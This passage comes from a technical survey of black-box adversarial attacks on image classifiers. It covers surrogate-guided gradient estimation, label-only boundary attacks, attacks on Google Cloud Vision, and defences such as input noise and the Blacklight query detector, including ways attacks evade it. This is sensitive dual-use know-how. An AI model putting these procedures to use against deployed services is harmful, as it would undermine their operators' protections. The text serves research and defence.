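Here v and r_i are unit vectors, and r_i is chosen at random perpendicular to v. The attacker measures the slope along each u_i with a one-sided difference, multiplies u_i by that slope and averages the results. The probes have no component along the surrogate's gradient at λ = 0 and all point along it at λ = 1.

A fixed λ is risky. If v is at right angles to the true gradient, Cheng and colleagues' error formula gives a cosine of about √((1 − λ)n/d) for n probes, so λ = 0.5 wastes half the queries. They therefore derived the best λ for each value of α. For 50 probes on Inception-v3, their rule works out as follows:

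- If the cosine is below 0.0019, about what chance would give, leave v out of the probes.
- Between 0.0019 and 0.019, mix v with random directions, giving v more weight as the cosine rises.
- Above 0.019, follow v and make no random probes.

This rule gives the best estimate only for probes built this way. At a cosine of 0.019, measuring v separately and adding 50 random probes would raise it to about 0.024, but this would take 50 more queries, so skipping the random probes is often sensible.

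To apply the rule, the attacker has to estimate α. The slope along v is α times the length of the true gradient, so the attacker must estimate that length too. The squared slope along a random unit vector equals, on average, the squared gradient length divided by d. To estimate the length, Cheng and colleagues measure ten such slopes, multiply their mean square by d and take the square root. They repeat this only every ten steps because the length changes slowly. A step that relies on the surrogate alone then takes about three queries.

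They tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The L2 bound was generous, at 16.4 for an Inception input. The table gives the mean number of queries for successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Attacked model | Random directions | With the surrogate | Random directions on tiles | Tiles and surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
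| Inception-v3 | 1,309 (97.7%) | 745 (98.1%) | 910 (99.1%) | 649 (99.1%) |
| VGG-16 | 749 (99.8%) | 331 (99.6%) | 372 (100%) | 250 (99.8%) |
| ResNet-50 | 673 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) | 429 (99.7%) | 232 (99.6%) |

Using the surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43–61% without tiles and by 29–46% with them. The reduction was largest for ResNet-50, the attacked model most like the surrogate. With λ fixed at 0.5, the attack on Inception-v3 took 1,119 queries, so most of the benefit came from adjusting λ.

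Cheng and colleagues also found that the surrogate's gradient becomes less useful as the attack proceeds. The early steps probably use up the directions that the two models share.

### Probing only along surrogate gradients

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) follows the Bandits attack but replaces its random directions with gradients from surrogates. At each step, the attacker picks one of several surrogates at random, computes its gradient at the current picture, and uses that gradient to test the running guess at the target's gradient.

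The search can only find the part of the true gradient that lies in the span of the surrogate gradients, meaning the directions the attacker can build by adding multiples of them. If five surrogate gradients are at right angles to each other and each has a cosine of 0.05 with the true gradient, their best combination has a cosine of √5 × 0.05, or about 0.11. The attacker can raise this limit by adding surrogates, but not by making more queries. Yan and colleagues use *dropout* to create variants of a surrogate with little computation, switching off a random selection of its units before computing each gradient.

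Their main ImageNet test used three ResNets they had trained on 75,000 pictures outside the attacked models' training data. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attacked model | Bandits: mean queries | Median | Failures | Subspace Attack: mean queries | Median | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 887 | 222 | 4.2% | 462 | 96 | 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net | 1,437 | 552 | 12.1% | 680 | 160 | 4.2% |
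| SENet | 1,055 | 300 | 6.4% | 456 | 66 | 1.9% |

Adding surrogates to gradient estimation roughly halved the mean number of queries and cut failures by about two thirds or more. But Square Attack, a search method that uses no surrogate, later needed less than half as many queries as these surrogate-guided attacks on Inception-v3 and failed less often under the same perturbation bound and query limit.

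The attack works much better with good surrogates. On CIFAR-10, with surrogates trained on only 2,000 pictures, it averaged 519 queries without dropout and failed on 9.6% of images. Dropout reduced the failures to 0.3%. With surrogates trained on the attacked model's own 50,000 training pictures, the attack averaged 59 queries without dropout, but a real attacker rarely has that data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that knowing the attacked model's training data or its number of classes inflates transfer results. They also extended their framework to query-based attacks.

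### Searching among ready-made patterns

A surrogate can also supply complete adversarial patterns for the attacker to search through. Huang and Zhang's attack, TREMBA, first trains a generator network on the surrogates. The generator's encoder turns a picture into a short code, and its decoder turns the code into a perturbation within the bound. Training adjusts both halves until the perturbations make the surrogates give the chosen wrong answer. The attacker then runs NES on the code, querying the attacked model with each decoded perturbation added to the picture.

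The next table covers the tench test, which had a limit of 50,000 queries. Huang and Zhang adjusted the averages to penalize each method for its extra failures.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| NES from a transferred PGD example | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
| P-RGF | 6,951 | 10,221 | 11,563 | 14,596 |
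| P-RGF from a transferred PGD example | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

TREMBA needed 8 to 14 times fewer queries than NES and succeeded on 96–99% of pictures. Its generator was trained to fool classifiers, while AutoZOOM's autoencoder was trained to rebuild ordinary pictures. AutoZOOM also searched a compressed space but succeeded on at most 32% of pictures in the same test, so the smaller number of dimensions can't be the main reason for TREMBA's results. TREMBA's perturbations for the tench contained patterns like fish scales, which other networks also associate with fish.

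TREMBA requires a separate generator for each target class, so an attacker who might target any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would have to train 1,000 generators. Training also used nearly all of ImageNet's validation images, but it takes no queries to the target model.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced the search to one number per surrogate. Their attack, BASES, gives each of 20 networks a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

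1. Start with equal weights. Run PGD on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses and submit the resulting picture.
2. If it fails, pick one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with its weight raised and one with it lowered.
3. Run PGD again for each set and submit both pictures.
4. Keep the weights that gave the attacked model the lower loss, then repeat with another surrogate.

Every query is therefore a finished attempt that already fools most of the surrogates. With a bound of 0.063, targeted attacks averaged 3.0 queries on VGG-19, with 95.9% success, and 1.8 on both DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, with over 99% success. In Cai and colleagues' runs, TREMBA took 70 to 100 queries on the same three networks and succeeded on 85–91% of pictures. Updating the weights with the attacked model's exact gradient worked no better than using these paired queries, so the search loses very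 little by relying on queries.

Much of this success comes from ordinary transfer. VGG-19 put the first picture, made with equal weights, in the target class 54% of the time, and feedback raised this to 96% within 50 queries. The 20 surrogates included two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt. An attacker who doesn't know the model's family can use surrogates from many families, as Cai and colleagues did, but each attempt then takes more computation. With 20 surrogates, making one picture took about 18 seconds on their graphics card.

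Their results were weaker against a kind of model that was rare among the surrogates. They generated a series of pictures by attacking VGG-19 in place of the real target, then submitted the saved pictures in sequence to other classifiers that returned only labels. This succeeded on nearly all test pictures against five convolutional networks. Against the large vision transformer ViT-L/16, the success rate reached only 63%, up from 18% on the first query. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer.

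More recent tests found a similar drop. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) allowed each attack at most 100 queries. MCG, one of the two attacks that *BlackboxBench* ranks highest, trains a generator across surrogates so that it can adapt quickly to a new model. It succeeded on 83% of pictures against ResNet-50, using about four queries per success. Its success rate was only 49% on ConvNeXt, 24% on the transformer Swin and 21% on MambaVision, which combines a transformer with another kind of sequence model. A poor match with the surrogates may explain only part of this drop, because newer networks are often harder to attack anyway and Song and colleagues were promoting a rival attack. MCG took 19 hours to train and then over 17 minutes to attack each picture.

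### Changing methods as pictures get harder

Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, asked when an attacker should stop relying on surrogates. For a service that returns only the top label and its score, they compared surrogate-based attacks with the version of NES that Ilyas and colleagues had designed for this setting. They used 100 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05.

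The PRISM attack starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards a goal picture, the one the attacker wants to disguise. At each step, about ten surrogates supply a gradient that keeps the image in the target class, and the permitted distance from the goal picture shrinks. The attacker makes no queries until the image is within ε of the goal picture. A variant, PRISM_R, uses a random selection of the surrogates at each step, which gives it more varied directions to try.

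The attacks that needed fewer queries to succeed failed on more pictures. On Inception-v3, an ordinary ensemble attack needed a median of 2 queries but succeeded on only 26% of pictures when allowed up to 1,000. PRISM needed 11 and succeeded on 69%, and PRISM_R needed 14 and succeeded on 75%. NES succeeded on 88% but took tens of thousands of queries. Juuti and colleagues therefore recommend trying a transferred example first, then PRISM up to about 50 queries, PRISM_R up to 1,000, and NES for the remaining pictures. The table gives success rates and mean queries for the successful attacks.

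| Attacked model | NES alone | Surrogate methods, up to 1,000 queries | Surrogate methods, then NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 88%, 44,158 | 74%, 107 | 94%, 13,477 |
| ResNet-101 | 89%, 32,864 | 94%, 30 | 100%, 2,882 |
| VGG-16 | 94%, 28,875 | 91%, 37 | 97%, 3,497 |
| ResNet-152 | 91%, 34,689 | 98%, 28 | 100%, 1,419 |

The reported reduction in queries of up to three orders of magnitude comes from the surrogate methods on the two ResNets, which were related to several of the surrogates. The full sequence of methods reduces queries by only a factor of 2 to 24, because a few hard images still need NES and dominate the average. Juuti and colleagues also chose when to switch methods using the same experiments they used to measure the reduction, so an attacker facing a new model may save fewer queries.

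The attack again worked better when a surrogate was related to the target. Adding VGG-11, a smaller network from the same family, to the surrogates raised the success rate against VGG-16 from 54% to 85%.

### Four attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Several of these attacks also worked on Google's commercial image-labelling service, but the tasks differed greatly.

| Attack | Goal | ε | Pictures | Success | Queries |
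|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 2017 | Two skiers labelled as a dog | 0.10 | 1 | Yes | about 20,000, estimated |
| PRISM_R, 2019 | The same skiers labelled as a dog-like animal | 0.10 | 1 | Yes | about 500 |
| TREMBA, 2019 | Any new top label | 0.05 | 10 | 90% | 8 |
| BASES, 2022 | Any new top label | 0.047 | 100 | 91% | 2.9 |

The two attacks on the skiers can be compared because they used the same photograph, the same bound and nearly the same goal. The 2017 attack by Ilyas and colleagues also counted the target label as success. The later attack used about 40 times fewer queries, but that figure relies on an estimate of the earlier attack's query count, which Juuti and colleagues worked out from its roughly 170 gradient steps. Google had also retrained the service by 2019, and the old adversarial picture no longer fooled it. The retraining probably made the later attack harder, so the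 new method might have needed even fewer queries on the old service. With only one photograph, though, the factor could be much too high or too low by chance.

The figures of 8 and 2.9 queries come from a much easier task, in which replacing the top label with a near-synonym counts as success. They aren't evidence that TREMBA or BASES could make a classifier label a photo of skiers as a dog in so few queries.

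### What a guarantee costs

All of these attacks can fail, so Chistyakova and Pautov's guarantee for "Contract and Conquer" would be valuable if an attacker could use it. Their theorem says that the attack, which trains a new surrogate and shrinks the search region after each failure, must fool the attacked model by round n, where

$$(n-1)\,\ln\frac{1}{t}\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\delta\gamma}{\beta}$$

The initial search region has an L-infinity radius of δ, and its limit on the next move shrinks by a factor of t each round. The constant γ limits how steeply any surrogate's output can change. On its training pictures, a surrogate must give the correct label a lead of at least 2β over every other label.

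In the proof, the distance between two successive examples shrinks by at least the factor t each round. Once it is below β/γ, the new surrogate must give both examples the same label. That surrogate has already learned the attacked model's label for the earlier example. So if the later example fools the surrogate, the earlier one must already have fooled the attacked model. The proof assumes that every surrogate can be fooled in its shrinking region, which is doubtful. The attacker also can't calculate n in advance, because γ covers surrogates that don't exist yet.

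The guarantee requires more rounds than the experiments allowed. Chistyakova and Pautov set t to 0.99 and δ to 0.125. Suppose β is 0.25 and γ is 100, which is just steep enough for a change of 0.005 in every pixel value to move one class's probability by 0.5. Then δγ/β is 50, and the guarantee takes effect after ln 50 / ln(1/0.99), or about 390 rounds. Each round requires training a new network and making at least one query. With the 300 queries for the first training set, the total is at least about 690, which exceeds the experiments' limit of 500. With these values, the reported successes would therefore have come from ordinary transfer before the guarantee applied.

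The guarantee also doesn't ensure a small change. With labels only, the average L-infinity change was 0.153 on ResNet-50 and 0.165 on the transformer ViT-B. Both exceed the stated radius of 0.125, so some runs must have searched a larger region. With scores, the averages were 0.122 and 0.144. GeoDA, a label-only attack without a surrogate, averaged 0.180 and 0.190 with slightly more queries. Training a surrogate for each picture therefore made label-only changes about 13–15% smaller than GeoDA's. They were still around three times the usual bound of 0.05, even though the attack had the easier goal of causing any wrong label.

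## Missing scores, rounding, noise and query detection

Finite differences work if the attacked model evaluates exactly the picture it receives and returns its scores at full precision. A hosted service may instead round the picture, round or hide the scores, add noise, or refuse queries that look like earlier ones.

### How long should a probe be?

Suppose the attacker measures a slope from f(x + h) and f(x − h), and each returned value may be wrong by up to u. The function's curvature contributes an error of up to Mh²/6, where M is an upper bound on the size of the third derivative. The difference between the two values can be wrong by 2u, and dividing by 2h leaves u/h. The total error is therefore at most

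$$E(h)=\frac{M h^2}{6}+\frac{u}{h}$$

A shorter probe reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length and the error that remains:

$$h^*=\Big(\frac{3u}{M}\Big)^{1/3},\qquad E(h^*)=\frac{M\,(h^*)^2}{2}$$

For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the true slope is 3 and M is 6. If the service rounds to two decimals, u is 0.005, the best h is about 0.14 and the error is at most 0.055. With ZOO's h of 0.0001, both values round to 1.00 and the measured slope is zero. With h = 0.1, the rounded values are 1.33 and 0.73, and the measured slope is exactly 3.

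Because of the cube root, making the scores a thousand times more precise makes the best h only ten times smaller. Single-precision numbers near 1 have a rounding error of about 0.00000006, which makes the best h in this example 0.003. ZOO uses a smaller h, but its error would still be only about 0.0006. An attacker can't calculate the best h for a real classifier, because M is unknown and many networks have sharp bends where the third derivative doesn't exist. The formula still shows that making h as small as possible can increase the error.

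### Rounded pictures, rounded scores and noisy scores

The table shows how three kinds of interface affect the estimated slope for a single pixel value, using ZOO's probe and a probe one full colour step long.

| Interface | h = 0.0001 | h = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only 8-bit pictures | Slope always zero | Slope measured normally |
| Rounds scores to two decimals | Slope in multiples of 50 | Slope in multiples of 1.3 |
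| Adds independent noise of 0.01 to each score | Standard error of 71 | Standard error of 1.8 |

An 8-bit picture stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart, so ZOO's change of 0.0001 is lost to rounding and both probes become the original picture. The attacker can fix this by making a larger change. A change of one level is still small enough for the curvature error to be negligible in the x³ example.

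NES has the same problem in a milder form. With its search width of 0.001, a value that starts on one of the 256 levels moves to another only if its random change exceeds half a step, which happens for about 5% of values. The service therefore receives a probe in which about 13,400 of Inception-v3's 268,203 values have moved by a full step and the rest haven't moved. If the attacker multiplies the measured slope by the vector they meant to send, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient falls to about 52% of its usual size, and making up for this takes 3.7 times as many queries. Rounding the probe in advance and using the rounded vector in the calculation avoids almost all of the loss.

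Rounded scores are harder to work around. Suppose that moving every value by 0.004 in the right direction raises the loss by 3, and that all values affect it equally. Each slope is then about 0.003, and a two-sided probe of one colour step changes the loss by 0.00002. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.01, nearly all single-pixel measurements come out as zero. A random probe with the same typical change per value changes the loss √d times as much, by about 0.011, which is just enough to show up. Square Attack and the parsimonious attack change whole blocks by up to 0.1, so they should tolerate rounding even better.

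In a targeted attack, rounding can also remove the signal completely. Inception-v3 gave ZOO's bagel image a 0.0006% probability of being a grand piano, which a two-decimal interface would report as 0.00. The attacker then can't take the logarithm of the piano's probability or tell whether a change has doubled it.

Averaging repeated queries reduces independent noise but not rounding error, because an interface that rounds returns the same number each time for the same input. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and pixel values 0.0002 apart, each pair of noisy scores gives a slope with a standard error of 0.01 × √2 / 0.0002, or about 71. Averaging 5,000 pairs reduces this to 1, so estimating the slope for one pixel value takes 10,000 queries.

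### Starting from a picture of the target class

A service that returns scores for only a few top classes usually gives no score for the target class. Ilyas and colleagues get round this by starting with a photograph of the target class, which already has the right label but looks nothing like the picture they want to disguise. Their partial-information attack gradually turns one into the other:

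1. Move every pixel value of the target-class photograph to within 0.5 of its value in the original picture.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target class's score with NES and take a step that raises it.
3. Reduce the permitted distance from the original by 0.001. If the target class drops out of the returned list, try smaller steps, and if those fail too, allow a little more distance again.
4. Repeat until the picture is within ε of the original and has the target class as its top label.

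The target class stays on the list throughout, so its score is always available. On Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 pictures using only the top label and its score. The median was 49,624 queries, 4.3 times the median for NES with all the scores, and would have cost about $120 at Clarifai's 2018 price. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues had tested the attack with the top ten scores, and it succeeded on 95.5% of pictures with a mean of 104,342 queries, 4.2 times the mean with all the scores.

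The schedule seems to account for most of these queries. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 steps. At 50 pairs of queries per step, the attack uses 45,000 queries, which is close to the reported median. An attack that reduced the distance faster might need far fewer queries, but it could lose the target class.

### Making a score out of labels

A service that returns only the top label has, in effect, rounded its scores as far as possible. The label is constant on each side of a decision boundary, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the target label counts as 1 and any other label as 0, ZOO's probe would measure a slope of 5,000 when the boundary lies between its two points and 0 otherwise.

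Ilyas and colleagues replace the missing score with a proxy that measures how well the label withstands noise. They make 50 copies of the current picture, add a different random change of up to 0.001 to each value, and query all of them. If only the top label is visible, the proxy score is in effect the share of copies that receive the target label. If the service returns a ranked list, the score also depends on how high the target class ranks. A picture well inside the target region scores higher than one near its edge, so the attacker can run the partial-information attack on the proxy.

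Each proxy score takes 50 queries, which is why the attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, 54 times as many as the partial-information attack. It succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures and would have cost about $6,500 per picture. The proxy is also imprecise. If half of all possible copies would keep the label, the share measured from 50 copies has a standard error of 0.07, seven times the noise in the third row of the table above.

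The proxy only varies very close to the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat, random changes of up to 0.001 per value typically move a picture towards or away from it by an L2 distance of 0.0006. When the picture is more than about 0.001 inside the boundary, nearly every copy keeps its label and the slope is again close to zero. The attack gets useful measurements because the shrinking distance limit keeps pushing the picture against the edge of the target region. Noise this small also never reaches half a colour step, so an 8-bit service would receive 50 identical copies of any picture already stored in 8 bits, and the attacker would have to use larger noise.

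### Skiers labelled as a dog

The partial-information attack was made for services like Google Cloud Vision, which had several thousand labels and published no list of them. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of skiers for which Google did not return the label "dog". They started from a photograph of a dog and altered it until it was within 0.1 of the skier photograph. The result looked like skiers to a person, but Google's top label was "dog", with a score of 91%.

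The attack needed only a score for "dog" that changed as the picture changed, not the full list of classes or true probabilities. The service still recognised much of the scene, giving "snow" 84% and "winter" 67%. Because it could assign several labels at once, the attack didn't have to suppress these.

In the 2017 paper, Ilyas and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack on the same service, using a picture labelled "weapon" and "firearm". They minimized the highest score of any label similar in meaning to "gun", again with ε = 0.1, twice the bound of the ImageNet tests. They demonstrated each attack on a single picture, so the results prove that limited scores don't make a commercial service safe, but don't give a success rate.

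### Following the decision boundary

Later label-only attacks made much better use of each label by measuring the boundary directly. The best known is HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built around a point that already has the wrong label. For a targeted attack, this can again be a photograph of the target class. Each round has three steps:

1. Search along the line between this point and the original picture, halving the interval each time, until the point lies almost on the boundary.
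2. Query B short random steps from there and use the labels to estimate which direction leads most directly into the adversarial region.
3. Move in that direction, shrinking the step until the label is still the desired one, then return to the boundary.

The direction estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where u_b is a random vector of length 1, δ is the probe length, and φ is 1 if the label counts as a success and −1 if it doesn't. On the boundary, about half of all short steps succeed, so each label reveals whether the slope along u_b is positive or negative.

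A sign turns out to be nearly as useful as the slope itself. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate the quality of such an estimate for q perpendicular random directions. Its squared cosine with the true gradient averages

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\Big)$$

With 100 labels on an Inception-v3 picture, this gives a cosine of about 0.0155. NES gets only 0.0137 from 100 queries with full scores, because it uses two queries to measure each slope. So at the boundary, labels work at least as well as scores do in NES. Label-only attacks need many queries because the attacker starts from a picture far from the original and has to return to the boundary after every move.

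The probes must also be very short. The error bound for HopSkipJump grows with δ²d², so the attack sets the probe length δ proportional to 1/d. Even a probe of L2 length 1, spread over 268,203 values, changes each one by only 0.0019, about half a colour step. An 8-bit interface would therefore round away most or all of the probe, so the attacker would have to use a longer one and accept a less accurate direction.

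Xu and colleagues compare HopSkipJump with its successors on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average L2 change remaining after a given number of queries to Inception-v4, where lower is better.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| QEBA, which probes a smaller space | 16.5 | 3.7 | 18.0 | 9.3 |
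| ARS-OPT-S, smaller space and momentum | 25.0 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| PARS-OPT, momentum and two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 12.3 |

These attacks use the same improvements that worked with scores. Searching fewer dimensions cuts the final untargeted change to about a third of HopSkipJump's. Surrogates help most when queries are few. They are less useful in targeted attacks, where the best method at 20,000 queries doesn't use any. ARS-OPT-S also made smaller targeted changes than HopSkipJump against a Swin transformer, averaging 3.8 after 20,000 queries compared with 12.8.

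A change below 16.4 counts as a success in this test, which is a lenient threshold. The target was always the next class in ImageNet's list, which often puts related classes side by side, so many targets were probably easier than random ones.

Under an L-infinity bound, the strongest label-only attacks search over the signs of the changes, much like the block searches that use scores. RayS moves every input value up or down by the same distance and looks for the smallest distance at which the label changes. It then flips the signs in ever smaller blocks and keeps the flips that shorten that distance. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *GuidedRay* that, at ε = 0.03, RayS fooled an ImageNet network on 68% of pictures within 1,000 queries and on 93% within 5,000. HopSkipJump fooled it on 19% within 5,000. Hiding the scores therefore does little to stop an untargeted attack.

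In the targeted test, RayS never succeeded on ImageNet, because few combinations of signs lead to one particular class. Yuan and colleagues' attack, GuidedRay, takes its first signs from the difference between the original and a picture of the target class. Such directions reached the target class at some distance in 10% of trials, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from pictures of other classes. GuidedRay generates many variations of the target-class picture and tests the direction from each with one query. Within 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 40% of ImageNet pictures with one example of the target class and on 77% with thirty. But these figures are for ε = 0.2, which is four times the usual bound and allows changes that are clearly visible in many photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it succeeded on 81% of pictures at ε = 0.03.

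### Adding noise on purpose

A service can make all these measurements harder by adding a little random noise to every picture it receives. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested this against eight query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It reports that the noise neutralizes most of them, while the classifier keeps almost all of its accuracy and speed. This fits the linear model, in which random changes mostly cancel. The noise has little effect on an ordinary picture's score, but the attacker is trying to detect even smaller effects.

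How much protection the noise gives depends on how it compares with the attacker's probes. Suppose that the service adds noise of standard deviation s to each value and that NES probes with width σ. If the loss is nearly linear, a pair of probes changes it by an amount proportional to 2σ, while the two independent doses of noise add an error proportional to √2·s. To get the same cosine as before, the attacker has to multiply the number of queries by

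$$1+\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With s = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, that is a factor of 51. If the attacker widens the probe to 0.01, the factor drops to 1.5. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same general conclusion, that protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's. The paper finds that a high ratio is also needed against attackers who adapt to the defence. It proposes fine-tuning the classifier on noisy pictures so that it tolerates more noise without losing accuracy.

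The noise harms coordinate methods far more because it affects every pixel value, while the probe changes only one. If the noise and the probe both have a size of 0.01, an attacker on Inception-v3 would need to average about 134,000 repeated slope estimates to reduce the noise to the size of the slope itself.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports how quickly noise stops an attack. The experiment tested whether attackers could disguise their queries with added noise, but this noise interferes with the attacker's measurements in the same way as noise from the service. The table gives success rates over 20 runs per setting on CIFAR-10. Boundary Attack is an early label-only method that takes random steps near the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original.

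| Noise per value | NES with scores | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack | Parsimonious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 0.0005 | 80% | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 60% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 15% | 5% | 85% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 5% | 45% | 0% |

The NES column fits the formula fairly well. Without noise, the attack took a median of 1,961 queries. If its probes had the original width of 0.001, noise of 0.005 would raise this to about 26,000 and noise of 0.01 to about 100,000, the test's limit. HopSkipJump fails so early because its probes are much shorter. The parsimonious attack's failure is harder to explain, because its blocks change each value by about 200 times the noise that stopped it. Its implementation may have depended on exact comparisons between recorded scores.

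### Other ways to spoil the answers

In one of the three further defences that *RobustBlack* summarizes, the service adds noise to the network's hidden features instead of to the picture. According to the work that *RobustBlack* cites, this resists query attacks better than input noise does and reduces accuracy very little. Like input noise, it is random, so an attacker who can make enough queries can average some of it away.

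The defence Adversarial Attack on Attackers alters a network's output scores to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction. It preserves the classifier's accuracy and makes its confidence scores more realistic. But it doesn't hinder attacks that use only the predicted labels, because it leaves those labels unchanged.

Unknown preprocessing can also protect a model unintentionally. Many services crop, shrink or compress a picture before classifying it. If an attacker changes only pixels that the service then crops out, they learn nothing about the model from that query. *RobustBlack* cites a finding that attacks unaware of the preprocessing are seven times less effective, but attacks designed to account for it easily overcome the problem. Secret preprocessing therefore mainly delays attackers until they work out what it does.

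### Recognising a series of near-identical pictures

A query attack has to submit many versions of one picture, whereas ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, looks for this pattern. Comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million stored ones took them 23 minutes, so the detector compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round every colour value to a multiple of 50 on the 0–255 scale, which removes most small changes.
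2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 50 neighbouring values (20 for smaller colour pictures).
3. Convert each run into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret key, so that an attacker can't predict the result.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint, and flag the picture if more than 25 of them match any stored fingerprint.

Two nearly identical pictures share most of their runs, so they also share most of their largest hash values. Fingerprints for a million pictures take up about two gigabytes. The detector flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures by mistake. The table shows the results for targeted attacks on ImageNet.

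| Attack | Median queries without the defence | Queries until first detection | Share of queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| NES with labels only | over 100,000 | 6 | 95.2% |
| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |
| Parsimonious attack | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |

The last column matters most, because an attacker whose account is banned can open another. Blacklight rejects every query it flags, whoever sends it. With this rule, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector, Stateful Detection, also detected the attacks but cleared its memory after each alarm. On CIFAR-10 it flagged less than 2% of the queries, and 78–100% of persistent attacks still succeeded. Blacklight's ImageNet test used 50 images per attack, so it could have missed a true success rate of a few percent.

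Li and colleagues also tested ways to evade their own detector. Attackers who rotated, shifted or enlarged their queries still succeeded in some runs, but the detector flagged every successful attack. An attacker who waited for the service to clear its stored fingerprints would have needed about 1,100 clearances in the fastest case, which would take three years with daily clearing. Detection was weaker when the attacker could make larger changes. At four times the usual bound, the detector caught only 40% of Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the threshold from 25 matches to 15 raised this to 95% for Boundary Attack but left the rate for HopSkipJump unchanged, and it increased the false alarm rate to 0.74%.

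Other researchers have since found larger gaps in detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some label-only attacks can bypass Blacklight. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a detection rate of 0% for an attack designed to use few queries. A detector that caught every attack from 2020 may therefore miss later ones. Similarity detectors can also flag legitimate users who send similar pictures, such as consecutive frames from a security camera.

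A defender can also watch for accounts that send many pictures whose two most probable classes are almost tied, since label-only attacks use most of their queries on such pictures. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection* points out that an attacker who has reached the boundary may already be close to success, so the alarm can come late.

### Why substitutes get through

Most of these defences interfere with attempts to compare the model's scores for slightly different versions of one picture. An attacker with a substitute model makes those comparisons on their own computer, where the scores are exact and the defender cannot count the queries.

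Hiding, rounding or altering the scores doesn't affect a substitute trained on labels. Input noise hardly affects it either, because a defence that preserves accuracy must leave most labels of ordinary pictures unchanged. The finished example must still fool the target after noise is added, but random changes mostly cancel, and the attacker can look for an example that the substitute misclassifies by a wide margin. Preprocessing may remove some of the example's fine detail, but some transfer attacks account for this by resizing the picture at random while computing gradients.

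Blacklight can't stop transferred examples, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The finished example may be the only version of the picture the service receives, so its fingerprint has nothing to match. Training a substitute by repeatedly altering the same few pictures could still raise an alarm, but an attacker can avoid this by using varied pictures or downloading a surrogate. Attacks that use a surrogate to choose their queries sometimes escape detection too. BASES, for example, can succeed with its first picture, before a similarity detector has anything to compare it with.

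Li and colleagues therefore combined Blacklight with a classifier trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack never succeeded against this combination. The training provided all of that protection, while Blacklight detected the query attacks as well as before.

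## What black-box attacks show about robustly trained models

The classifier that Li and colleagues paired with Blacklight had gone through *adversarial training*, a defence that changes the model instead of its interface. At each training step, the defender attacks the current network, usually with a few steps of PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered pictures their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

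$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

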